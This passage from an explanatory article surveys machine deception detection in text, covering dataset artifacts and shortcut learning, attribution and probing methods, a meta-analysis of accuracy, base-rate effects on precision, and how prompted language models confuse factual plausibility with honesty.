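| Cue counts | Lost | Kept if counted | Only as summary measures | Mostly lost | None |
| TF-IDF n-grams | Only between neighbours | Given little weight, or deleted | Fragments | Kept | None |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Kept, up to a length limit | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Some |
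| Prompted language model | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Extensive |

World knowledge can help a model detect an impossible claim, but it can also lead the model to assess a statement's plausibility instead of its author's honesty.

### Why training finds shortcuts

All of the trained detectors above learn by the same principle. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give it as

*θ*\* = argmin (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

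Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to make the average loss ℓ between the verdicts *f*(*xᵢ*) and the labels *yᵢ* as small as possible. The formula doesn't refer to lying, so any feature can reduce the loss if texts that have it carry one label more often than texts in general do.

Dataset artifacts can reduce the training loss much more than real cues can. Suppose half the training texts are deceptive, and a real yes-or-no cue matches the label in 55% of them. A model using only that cue can lower its cross-entropy loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.688. A publisher's stock phrase that matches the label in 90% of texts can lower it to 0.325, an improvement more than 70 times as large. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it will tend to favour the phrase.

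In ISOT, a widely used collection of news articles, all the real news comes from Reuters and all the fake news comes from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Haroon's transformer separated the two perfectly, but so did support vector machines and logistic regression using TF-IDF weights. A detector can separate them this well by recognising Reuters' style, without learning anything about accuracy.

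*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways shortcuts arise, and deception datasets offer plausible examples of each. The label can produce the feature, as when people told to write a fake glowing review exaggerate their praise. A third factor can affect both, as when the publisher determines both an article's style and its label. Finally, the way researchers select texts can create the link. Ott and colleagues excluded first-time reviewers from the truthful half of their data, so a model could use any habit of experienced reviewers as a sign of honesty.

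Transformers have this problem too, because pretraining gives them good representations of topic, genre and tone, and fine-tuning can attach a label to any of these as easily as to a sign of lying. They can also learn to recognize an author's style. Loconte, Russo and colleagues had several opinions from each participant, so they kept each person's opinions together in either the training set or the test set.

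That precaution works because it removes the shortcut from the test. An ordinary random split leaves the shortcut in, since texts from one collection share the same artifacts. A detector that relies on them will score just as well on the test set as one that has learned something about deception.

A detector may not rely on an artifact even when the data contains one. In an Urdu news dataset that Haroon tested, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Cutting every article to at most 50 words lowered the transformer's F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model may have barely used length, but many real articles may also still have been shorter than the fakes after the cut.

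### Looking inside a detector

Researchers can read a linear model's weights directly to see how each feature affects the score, but overlapping features split the weight among them. "My", "husband" and "my husband" usually occur together, so a modest weight on one of them doesn't mean it is unimportant. The weights also don't show why a feature goes with a label, as "Chicago" illustrates.

Transformers have too many interacting weights for this, so attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a particular verdict. One such method, LIME, repeatedly deletes random words from a text, records how the detector's score changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word to different combinations of the other words. Each word in the 13-word hotel sentence has 4,096 such combinations, so the software usually estimates the average from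 a sample.

Suppose a detector gives a sentence containing "husband" an 80% chance of being deceptive, but only 60% when that word is deleted. The word appears to contribute 20 percentage points. But if "husband" and "anniversary" are each enough to produce the high score, deleting only one won't change it, and both will look irrelevant unless the method also tests deleting them together. Deleting words can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Even a perfect attribution would only identify the word, not show whether the model associates it with lying, holidays or paid writing. Attention weights aren't a reliable measure of a word's influence either, because later layers may not use the information one token draws from another.

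Probing tests what a model's internal representations contain. Researchers take the numbers *h*(*x*) from one layer and train a small classifier on them, often a linear one:

*g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *θ* + *β*.

If the probe can predict a property such as tense or topic, the layer contains information about it, but the detector may not use that information for its verdict. Probes also learn from labels, so a probe trained to detect deception in the hotel reviews could instead learn to distinguish TripAdvisor users from paid writers.

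Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise further problems in their work on factual truth. Researchers may label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classing the statement as true or false. A score of 0.5 can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor. Scaling scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't make them reliable probabilities.

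Changing the text and running the detector again gives more direct evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They found ten superficial patterns that went with particular labels, then had a language model edit each pattern out while keeping the meaning. They concluded that a classifier had been using a pattern if removing it reliably lowered the probability of the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Neither model used the remaining pattern, although it raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data.

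The same method suits deception detection, because rewording a fake review doesn't make it honest. But it is hard to change only one thing. Replacing "My husband and I" with "We" removes a possessive, a singular pronoun and a specific person, and shortens the sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this limit, and their method can't handle broad properties, such as topic or style, that a simple rule doesn't capture.

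Another approach is to compare the texts that a detector classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. Loconte, Russo and colleagues measured 26 cues in statements classified by FLAN-T5. Among correctly classified statements, truths and lies differed most consistently in length, complexity and analytical style. Among misclassified statements, they differed in almost none of the cues. The detector may therefore rely on these cues, but the same pattern would appear if it used other features that tend to accompany them.

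Prompted models can generate explanations for their verdicts, but these need checking too. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah and colleagues had models give a label first and a justification afterwards, so the justification cannot have influenced the label. The justifications often cited specific detail, vagueness, or fillers such as "um" and "uh". When they cited specific detail, between 57% and 86% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the model and dataset, but that doesn't show that detail determined the verdicts. When a justification cites fillers, researchers can test it by deleting them from the transcript and seeing whether the verdict changes.

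## Measured accuracy and what inflates it

Constâncio and colleagues reviewed 81 machine-learning studies of deception detection from 2011 to 2021, some of which also used voice or video, and found accuracies between 51% and 100%. Nineteen studies reported more than 90%. Differences between datasets probably explain much of this spread. In some datasets the lies and the truths come from different websites or different groups of people, so a detector can tell them apart by recognizing the source instead of the deception.

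### The average over 25 years

The broadest estimate comes from the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 models and pooled the 3,653 with enough information, which came from 161 reports and 97 datasets. The pooled models had an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

A plain average would be misleading, because one report can contribute dozens of models tested on the same texts. The researchers therefore converted each accuracy *p* to a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fitted an equation of this form:

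logit(*p*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁(*m* − 0.5) + dataset effect + report effect + error.

The dataset and report effects account for results from a particular dataset or report being generally high or low. They should also keep a heavily reused dataset from dominating the average. The share of texts in the larger class is *m*, so *β*₀ is the expected logit when lies and truths are equally common. It was 1.07, which converts to 74.4% accuracy.

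The adjustment for *m* is needed because high accuracy is easy to achieve on lopsided data. If 90% of the texts are truthful, a program that calls everything truthful is right 90% of the time. The fitted equation predicts only 83.6% accuracy for real detectors on such data.

### What goes with a high score

A second analysis added five features of each study to the equation. The table shows the predicted accuracy for each category, except two that had only one or two reports.

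| | Reports | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | | |
| Clear and verifiable | 21 | 82.2% |
| Clear but not verifiable (people told to lie) | 93 | 87.9% |
| Directly inferred (such as court verdicts) | 39 | 77.0% |
| Indirectly inferred (such as readers' impressions) | 32 | 12.8% |
| **Data source** | | |
| Offline experiment | 21 | 62.0% |
| Offline, real-life | 42 | 75.4% |
| Online experiment | 26 | 80.5% |
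| Online quasi-experiment (without full randomisation or control) | 57 | 84.7% |
| Online, real-life | 33 | 83.1% |
| Mixed | 6 | 96.5% |
| **Text representation** | | |
| Cue counts | 72 | 78.0% |
| Word and n-gram frequencies | 77 | 81.1% |
| Embeddings | 70 | 79.5% |
| Combinations | 52 | 81.9% |
| **Model** | | |
| Statistical (such as logistic regression) | 116 | 79.9% |
| Ensembles of models | 54 | 80.4% |
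| Neural networks | 70 | 80.2% |
| Transformers | 31 | 83.4% |
| Large language models | 12 | 78.7% |
| **Test procedure** | | |
| Cross-validation | 100 | 81.1% |
| Held-out part of the same dataset | 61 | 81.7% |
| Different dataset | 30 | 76.4% |

Most of these figures are above 74.4%, presumably in part because they reflect the studies' actual mix of balanced and imbalanced data. Only the differences within each group are informative.

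The choice of method makes little difference to accuracy. Accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher with embeddings than with plain cue counts, and 3.5 points higher with transformers than with older statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted rather than fine-tuned, do slightly worse than logistic regression and similar models. Testing a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on lowers accuracy by 4.7 points on average, although in some experiments accuracy fell to chance.

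The data matter more, with detectors scoring 18.5 points higher on online experiments than on offline ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that this is because online studies provide more training data. The median online experiment had 1,031 statements, compared with 277 for the median offline one. But among the larger categories, detectors score highest on online quasi-experiments, whose median dataset has exactly 1,600 statements. The full collection of hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues began is the same size, so those reviews probably make up much of the category.

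Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers establish ground truth. Detectors score 5.7 points higher when researchers label texts by whether they told people to lie than when they can check each statement. Loconte and colleagues suggest that such instructions separate truths from lies more cleanly than real life does. Scores are 5.2 points lower when researchers infer labels from evidence such as verdicts, as expected if some of those labels are wrong.

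The figure of 12.8% for indirectly inferred labels can't be taken literally, because reversing the verdicts of a detector that scored 12.8% on a two-way choice would make it 87.2% accurate. Nearly all the datasets with such labels also came from real-life online sources, so the equation can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source, and Loconte and colleagues advise caution about the estimate. The unexplained variation between datasets also rose from 0.29 to 2.73 when they added the five features, which is another reason for doubt because adding features normally reduces it. The other estimates for ground truth and data source come from the same equation, so they deserve some caution too.

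### An average or a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Embeddings and language models have barely improved on simpler techniques. Methods that rely on people rather than software have similar average accuracy, about 70% when trained coders score an account's content and 71% when interviewers make lying more mentally demanding. Perhaps these very different approaches get similar results because the words of a statement don't contain enough information to do better.

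Individual results vary widely around the 74.4% average. The variances between datasets and between reports are 0.29 and 0.55 on the logit scale, which gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.29 + 0.55), or 0.92. If logits follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of new studies on new datasets would have accuracies between 54% and 88%. Nearly half would exceed 75%, and about one in nine would fall between 70% and 75%. Chance differences between test samples account for 0.4% of the variation.

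The agreement between the average accuracies of manual and automated methods may also be a coincidence rather than evidence of a common limit, because the two averages have different biases. Researchers have often tested manual methods on the same statements they used to choose the cut-off, which inflates accuracy. Only 0.47% of the automated models have that problem, but many have other problems that could raise or lower their scores.

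The evidence for stagnation is stronger, at least up to 2025. The researchers searched for studies in March 2025 and again in January 2026 to cover the rest of 2025, but the second search left out one major computer science database. The meta-analysis includes no studies from 2026, and its evidence on large language models comes from 12 reports. It can't rule out that newer models do better, or that fine-tuning the largest ones would help.

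Its scope is also narrower than "deception" suggests. About 82% of the reports used only English data, and 64% studied outright fabrication rather than omissions or lies mixed with truth. The paper lists the exclusion of fake reviews and misinformation as a limitation, but the mention of fake reviews appears to be a slip, since they are the subject of 120 of the 289 reports. The researchers couldn't test for publication bias, so disappointing results may be missing, but they did record every model in each report rather than only the best one.

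### The hotel reviews

The hotel reviews are the most important dataset in this literature, used in 74 of the 289 reports, about a quarter. The original 800 were all positive, half from TripAdvisor and half from paid crowdworkers. A later extension added 800 negative reviews, and crowdworkers again wrote all the fakes. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the genuine negative reviews came from Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline, TripAdvisor and Yelp.

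The table combines Ott and colleagues' original results with those *Hidden in Plain Sight* reported 14 years later for the full 1,600 reviews.

| Detector | Reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | 160 | 53–62% |
| Parts of speech | 800 | 73.0% |
| LIWC categories | 800 | 76.8% |
| Single words | 800 | 88.4% |
| Words and word pairs | 800 | 89.6% |
| Words, word pairs and LIWC | 800 | 89.8% |
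| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 1,600 | 74.5% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 1,600 | 88.1% |
| LSTM | 1,600 | 90.5% |

Detectors that counted only grammatical or psychological categories had accuracies in the seventies. Using the words themselves added about 12 percentage points, and adding LIWC categories to the words made no significant difference. The extra accuracy therefore came from vocabulary, where traces of a particular website or writing task would be expected. GPT-4o was given at most ten labelled reviews in its prompt, so it had little opportunity to learn those traces. It scored 74.5%.

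RoBERTa's accuracy was about 20 points lower, at 67.9%, on another dataset in the same study, which has 320 transcripts of people describing others they liked or disliked. Each speaker told both truths and lies, so the truthful and deceptive transcripts come from the same source. RoBERTa had only a fifth as much data, which must explain part of the gap. But GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, to 55.7%, and it had no more than ten examples from either dataset.

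### Fake reviews on Yelp

A more direct test is to run the original method on reviews that people posted for their own reasons. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) did this in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, using Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants. They treated reviews as fake if Yelp's secret algorithm had marked them as suspicious and moved them to a separate public list.

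A repeat of the hotel experiment reached 88.8% accuracy, close to the original result. The same kind of detector was then tested on Yelp reviews selected to match that experiment. They covered popular Chicago hotels, gave four or five stars, and were half fake and half genuine. The detector reached only 67.6% on these reviews and 68.5% on restaurant reviews.

They also trained a detector on the crowdworkers' fakes and tested it on Yelp. Accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 54.9% across three versions of this experiment. In one version, the genuine training reviews also came from Yelp, so Yelp's fakes were the only kind of text in the test that the detector had not seen in training. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged 35% of the fakes and 21% of the genuine reviews. This is the result to expect if the detector had mostly learned to tell Yelp users from crowdworkers.

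The weak point of this comparison is Yelp's labels, because nobody outside the company knows which reviews were really fake. Suppose a detector is right about the truth with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

A detector that is really 88.8% accurate would score 67.6% if 27% of the labels were wrong. Fewer wrong labels would be enough if they also made training less effective. A secret filter could have an error rate like that, so wrong labels could explain part of the drop.

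Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the labels are mostly sound because reviewers on the list behave oddly. Three-quarters of them had posted at least six reviews in a single day, while 90% of other reviewers never posted more than three in a day. When the detector used five such measures as well as the reviews' words, its accuracy rose to about 86%. But the researchers suspect that Yelp's filter also uses behaviour. If it does, their detector may only have reconstructed the filter, and its accuracy is weak evidence that the reviews were fake.

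Their further explanation is that Yelp's fakers write more like genuine reviewers than crowdworkers do. The word frequencies behind this claim look unreliable, because they imply that "we" occurs only about five times in all 400 of the crowdworkers' reviews, yet the single fake review that Ott and colleagues print in full contains it five times. The accuracy figures don't depend on these frequencies.

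### Separating the lie from its source

An experiment can avoid these problems by varying honesty and source separately. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, did this with smartphone reviews. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Phone owners reviewed the phones they liked most and least, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating.

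They could then train the same kind of classifier on different pairs of groups:

| Fake reviews from | Genuine reviews from | What differs | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who own the phone | Participants who own the phone | Honesty | 60% | 70% |
| Participants who don't own it | Participants who own the phone | Honesty and ownership | 66% | 74% |
| Participants who own the phone | Amazon buyers | Honesty and source | 87% | 84% |
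| Participants who don't own it | Amazon buyers | All three | 88% | 88% |

The last row has the same design as the hotel reviews and about the same accuracy. When honesty was the only intended difference, accuracy for positive reviews was 28 points lower.

The researchers also had the classifier separate honest participants from Amazon buyers, with no lies in either group. It did this almost exactly as well as it separated lying participants from Amazon buyers, so lying added practically nothing to accuracy once the source differed. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake despite the "verified purchase" label, but a few fakes could hardly explain why two supposedly honest groups were so easy to tell apart.

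Even the 70% accuracy for negative reviews may be too high. The researchers told liars to write one- or two-star reviews but counted honest three-star reviews as negative, and nearly half of the phones that owners disliked most had three stars. The honest negative reviews were milder as a result, so a classifier could use tone to tell them from the fake ones. The honest reviews also used the past tense more, perhaps because people get rid of phones they dislike. The positive reviews don't have this ratings mismatch, so their 60% is probably the better estimate of how detectable these lies were.

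### Why "Chicago" predicts a fake review

Individual words can show what a detector has learned. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained logistic regression on all 1,600 hotel reviews, using TF-IDF weights for single words, and got an average F1 of 0.88. They trained it ten times on different parts of the data and kept the 30 words that were among the strongest predictors every time. Words that predicted a fake review included "Chicago", "hotel", "luxury", "husband", "vacation" and "experience". Words that predicted a genuine one included "location", "street", "river", "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "priceline".

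They then asked four language models to suggest explanations for the words. For "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium" (a hotel brand), the suggested explanation was that fake reviews often use generic terms and prominent names of places and brands. Adding all the suggestions to a prompt raised the models' accuracy in classifying the reviews by two to five percentage points, but they were still much less accurate than logistic regression.

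The suggestions also helped with other cities. A word-based detector trained on Chicago hotel reviews was 74.0% accurate on 480 reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Adding scores for how well each review fitted the suggested patterns raised this to 77.9%. City names were among the strongest signs of a fake review in these cities, as they were in Chicago.

The cues that separate fake from genuine reviews could still be peculiar to crowdworkers. In the other three cities, too, travellers wrote the genuine reviews and crowdworkers wrote the fakes, so crowdworkers' writing habits would carry over as well as signs of lying would. Another result suggests that much of the difference between the two groups is specific to this kind of data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 66.9% accurate with no guidance, but its accuracy fell to 59.9% when it first listed signs of deception from its general knowledge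 and then used the list. Only patterns derived from the dataset's own predictive words improved accuracy.

### Habits of liars and marks of the source

Some of the hotel words almost certainly reflect where the reviews came from. "Priceline" names one of the sites that supplied genuine negative reviews. The models' explanation, that genuine reviewers mention prices and booking platforms, sounds plausible but doesn't account for how the researchers built the collection. "Chicago" and "hotel" probably reflect the source too, because each crowdworker started with a hotel's name and website.

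Similarly, in the phone reviews, participants used "smartphone" and "camera" more than Amazon buyers did, even when both groups were honest. When Soldner and colleagues compared lying participants with Amazon buyers, the same words became leading signs of a fake positive review. From that comparison alone, a researcher might have concluded that liars prefer technical terms.

Words such as "bathroom", "floor" and "street" are more likely to reflect a real effect, since someone who has never stayed in a hotel has less to say about its layout. But that effect would come from missing experience rather than an intention to deceive. A guest who hated the hotel and was paid to praise it could still describe the bathroom. Soldner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers wrote all the reviews of hotels and electronics. A classifier had some success detecting fake reviews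 of things the writers didn't know, but did no better than chance when they lied about things they did know. In the phone study, lack of ownership likewise added four to six points to accuracy.

"Luxury" and the superlatives in the fakes may come from the instruction to make a hotel sound good. Real fraudsters often have the same aim, so exaggeration could help catch paid praise, but there is no reason to expect it in a false alibi. First-person words are even less dependable. "I" and "my" were signs of a fake hotel review, but in positive phone reviews, owners used "I" more than people pretending to own the phone.

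The remaining cues differed between honest and lying participants who came from the same platform and owned the phones they reviewed. Honest positive reviews contained more numbers, which fits the idea that true accounts are more specific. Dishonest negative reviews contained more words about money. These cues are the most likely in this data to reflect real habits of liars, but they come from one experiment on one product. Even combined with every other cue, they gave only 60% to 70% accuracy.

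### What a verdict is worth when lies are rare

Even a detector that achieves 74.4% without any help from artifacts would usually be wrong when it flagged a statement, if most of the statements it checked were honest. Suppose it recognises 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths, and someone runs it on 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies. It flags

- 0.744 × 50 ≈ 37 lies, and
- 0.256 × 950 ≈ 243 honest statements.

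Only 37 of the 280 flags, or 13%, are right. Flags from the student who called almost every hotel review truthful would be right slightly more often, about 16% of the time.

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of lies among all statements, *r* is the share of lies that the detector recognises and *s* is the share of truths that it recognises. The table applies it to three levels of accuracy, assuming in each case that *r* and *s* are equal.

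| Share of lies | 60% (positive phone reviews, same source) | 74.4% (average in the meta-analysis) | 90% (hotel reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 74% | 90% |
| 20% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| 5% | 7% | 13% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 8% |

The Yelp data show a similar effect. The F1 score for fake hotel reviews was about 0.69 when half the reviews were fake. It was 0.32 at the natural rate of 14%, even though the detector had been trained on data with that same mix.

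A stricter cut-off reduces false accusations but lets many more lies pass. Under the bell-curve model of cue strength, 74.4% accuracy corresponds to an effect size of about 1.3. At that effect size, if 5% of statements are lies and half the flags must be right, the detector can flag only about 12 statements in 1,000. Six of them would be lies, and the other 44 lies would pass.

Flags can still be useful for deciding what to check first. With the original cut-off, the 280 flagged statements contain 37 of the 50 lies, so an investigator would find about three-quarters of the lies by checking only 28% of the statements. Of the 720 unflagged statements, 13 are lies, or just under 2%.

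## Factual plausibility mistaken for honesty

Most of the cues described so far concern how people write or how much detail they give. Language models can also use the plausibility of a claim, which word counts can't capture. For instance, a modern model can flag a claim to have driven from London to New York as impossible. But plausibility is a poor guide to honesty, because liars usually try to say something plausible, some of what they say is true, and honest people are often mistaken.

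### When a fact-check can expose a lie

Imagine a detector that knows every relevant fact and calls a text deceptive whenever its claim is false. Let *a* be the share of deceptive texts that make false claims and *b* the share of honest texts that do. By Bayes' rule, finding a false claim changes the odds of deception like this:

odds after = odds before × *a*/*b*.

If 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements are false, finding that a statement is false multiplies the odds that it is a lie by nine. If honest statements are false as often as lies are, the finding doesn't change the odds.

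Camels store fat in their humps, but many people think they store water. Suppose everyone writes two arguments, one for what they believe and one for the opposite:

| The text says humps hold | The writer believes they hold | Verdict of a perfect fact-checker | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | Fat | Truthful | Truthful |
| Water | Fat | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Water | Water | Deceptive | Truthful |
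| Fat | Water | Truthful | Deceptive |

The fact-checker classifies both texts correctly if the writer knows that the fat answer is right, and misclassifies both if the writer believes the water answer. Its accuracy at detecting lies therefore equals the share of writers who know the truth. That share could be 90% for a well-known fact, but it would be 50% for a question that divides people evenly.

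Many lies also concern private matters that general knowledge can't settle. A model can classify it as plausible that brothers sometimes give each other lifts, but it can't determine whether Tom picked up the writer of the café statement.

### The DeFaBel corpora

Velutharambath and colleagues built three collections of short arguments, called DeFaBel, to separate honesty from factual accuracy. They started with 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. After a survey of 161 people, they kept the 30 statements on which beliefs differed most.

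For the first corpus, 171 German speakers wrote arguments in 2023 to convince a reader of assigned statements, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. They then reported whether they believed each statement. If they didn't, the researchers labelled the argument deceptive. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive.

People who argue for a view sometimes come to accept it, so if they are asked about their beliefs only afterwards, a deceptive text could be labelled honest. For the second version, in 2024 and 2025, participants therefore stated their beliefs before writing. They chose the statement they believed most strongly from five opposing pairs, confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. Then they argued both for it and for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers told them that their arguments would appear in a public forum and that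 convincing ones would earn a small bonus, though everyone received it. This produced 968 texts in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive in each language.

### Hardly any cues, and verdicts near chance

Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, tested 128 cues on the first corpus, including length, readability, sentiment and all the German LIWC categories. None correlated significantly with deception after correction for multiple testing. Without the correction, 13 did, though about six would be expected by chance. All 13 correlations were weaker than 0.1.

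The later study tested a smaller set of cues on all three corpora, and again none was significant. The strongest correlations in the English corpus were about 0.09. When half the texts are lies, a correlation *r* converts to an effect size by

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a *d* of 0.18, which is enough for about 54% accuracy. A cue needed a correlation of roughly 0.12 to pass the test in this corpus, and the average software-counted cue in earlier research would have a correlation of 0.13. The test could easily have missed one cue of that strength, but it should have detected many if most of the cues had been that strong.

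The researchers ran the same analysis on four older English corpora. Two contain essays for and against the writer's own opinion on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, and the smaller of the two also includes descriptions of friends. The third contains honest and invented plans for the coming week. For the fourth, people wrote seven true and seven false but plausible sentences on any topic.

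All four corpora had significant cues, but not the same ones. The strongest was the word "I" in DecOp, the larger set of opinion essays, where it was more common in honest texts (*r* = 0.30, or about 62% accuracy on its own). LIWC's "authenticity" score was higher for honest essays in both opinion corpora, but slightly lower for honest sentences in the open-topic corpus. Liars in DecOp also had a more varied vocabulary, contrary to the cognitive load account. This difference may only reflect length, since longer texts repeat more words and the honest essays were longer.

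The table shows accuracy on topics that the trained models had not seen. The cue-based models are logistic regression and three similar methods. The fine-tuned models are RoBERTa (2019) for English and GottBERT (2020) for German. The prompted models, all from 2024, are Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini.

| Corpus | Texts | Cue-based | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
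| DeFaBel, German, first version | 1,031 | 52–58% | 57% | 43–51% |
| DeFaBel, German, second version | 968 | 46–53% | 55% | 46–55% |
| DeFaBel, English | 804 | 47–53% | 53% | 47–52% |
| Opinions and friends | 1,200 | 57–66% | 62% | 49–51% |
| Opinions (DecOp) | 2,500 | 71–74% | 78% | 50–62% |
| Plans for the week | 1,640 | 62–63% | 70% | 54–57% |
| Sentences on any topic | 7,168 | 58% | 72% | 56–71% |

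No model worked on DeFaBel. GottBERT scored 57% on the first version by calling every text deceptive. The English test set has only 150 texts, so its scores could be off by about eight percentage points, but cross-validation on the other 654 gave similar results. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure either, since models did better on the smaller opinion corpus with only 800 training texts.

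World knowledge helps with the open-topic sentences. Cue-based models reached only 58%, but Mistral 7B reached 71% without training on the corpus. GPT-4o mini found just 27% of the lies, but 93% of the sentences it flagged were lies. People asked to lie about anything probably often wrote false statements of general fact, which a language model can recognise.

### Models that believe almost everyone

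The models in these tests were told in the prompt that an author may hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than accuracy, but they still had a strong truth bias. On the English DeFaBel training texts, Qwen 2.5 recognised 99% of the honest arguments but only 2% of the deceptive ones. Mistral 7B was the least biased, at 81% and 23%.

Velutharambath and colleagues then wrote a more detailed prompt that listed things to look for, such as contradictions, vagueness, manipulation and unnatural certainty. In one version the model gave its verdict first, and in the other it reasoned step by step about signs of deception before deciding. The table shows results for the English DeFaBel test set, with two larger models added.

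| Model | Lies recognised, verdict first | Truths recognised, verdict first | Lies recognised, reasoning first | Truths recognised, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 10% | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 19% | 85% | 57% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 23% | 71% | 41% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12% | 89% | 17% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 12% | 92% | 16% | 84% |

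When prompted to reason, Mistral went from labeling nearly every text truthful to labeling nearly every text deceptive. Its accuracy stayed at 47% to 48% because the test had equal numbers of lies and truths, so the gain on lies was offset by the loss on truths. Both versions of the prompt had the same list of warning signs, so the list alone can't explain the change. Perhaps a small model that has to write about signs of deception will find some in almost any persuasive text. The two larger models kept their truth bias with either version and were hardly more accurate.

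Labelled examples in the prompt helped only on some corpora. On DecOp, four examples similar in meaning to the text raised GPT-4o mini from 66% to 76% and Llama 3.1 8B from 61% to 74%. With the same method on the English DeFaBel texts, GPT-4o mini rose from 47% to 49% and Llama fell from 52% to 49%.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* offers a possible reason. Of the ten hotel reviews retrieved as most similar to a fake one, about seven were also fake. A model could beat chance on such reviews by copying the most common label among these examples. For court transcripts and descriptions of other people, only about five of the ten most similar examples had the right label, so copying would not have helped.

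### The reasons models gave for their mistakes

Under the simple prompt, the models had to give a verdict and then summarise their reason in a short phrase. Velutharambath and colleagues took the phrases that accompanied Mistral 7B's errors, grouped them by meaning and named each group by hand.

In the English DeFaBel corpus, Mistral wrongly flagged 72 honest arguments as deceptive. In 58 of these cases, its reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science or spread misinformation. A detector that treats honest errors as lies would be expected to make this mistake.

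The model's reasons for accepting 315 deceptive arguments as truthful were more varied. It cited accurate claims, common beliefs or scientific facts in 44 cases, truthful intent in 68 and an honest tone in 54, though it had no independent evidence of the writer's intent or the honesty of the tone. The most common reason for accepting a lie was that the writer was expressing personal beliefs or values in DecOp, and an honest tone in the corpus of weekly plans.

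Mistral gave these reasons after its verdicts, so the reasons can't have caused the verdicts. It also didn't check facts reliably. The researchers give an example of each of the four combinations in the camel table, and Mistral called all four texts truthful. It described both the claim that humps hold fat and the claim that they hold water as accurate. It seems to have accepted whatever a text asserted confidently. A more knowledgeable model would avoid that error, but even with perfect knowledge, its accuracy would only rise to the share of writers who knew the truth.

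The 2024 study found that a model's factual knowledge can affect its judgements where it should make no difference. In one test, models had to say whether an argument supported its statement, and every argument did. mDeBERTa (2021) got this right for 81% of the arguments for true statements but only 70% of those for false ones. This gap may have arisen because the arguments for false statements were less clear, but Mistral 7B (the 2023 version) scored 76% on both kinds.

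Asking about factual accuracy also made lie detection worse. With a single instruction, Mixtral 8x7B (2023) was 55% accurate when asked only about deception and 52% accurate when also asked about factual accuracy. In a conversational format, the same change lowered accuracy from 44% to 38%. On new statements, the best of the 2024 study's five prompts was 51% accurate, the same as random guessing.

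### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

If prompted models lack evidence about how people in a particular dataset lie, fine-tuning might supply it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* compared prompting with fine-tuning on 121 court transcripts labelled by verdict, the 320 descriptions of other people and the hotel reviews.

| Model | Court transcripts | Descriptions of others | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
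| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), prompted | 72% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 70% | 58% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024), prompted | 72% | 55% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 75% | 67% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (2024), prompted | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| RoBERTa (2019), fine-tuned | 76% | 68% | 88% |

Fine-tuning improved Llama's accuracy by 29 percentage points on the hotel reviews but hardly changed it on the other two datasets. The hotel reviews are the largest dataset, but also the one where truths and lies come from different sources. The prompted scores are the best of several configurations, so they slightly overstate how well prompting works.

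GPT-4o's 80% on the court transcripts is harder to interpret. With so few transcripts, the score could be about seven points too high or too low by chance. The recordings come from public trials, so the model could also have recognised some cases from news of the verdicts in its pretraining data.

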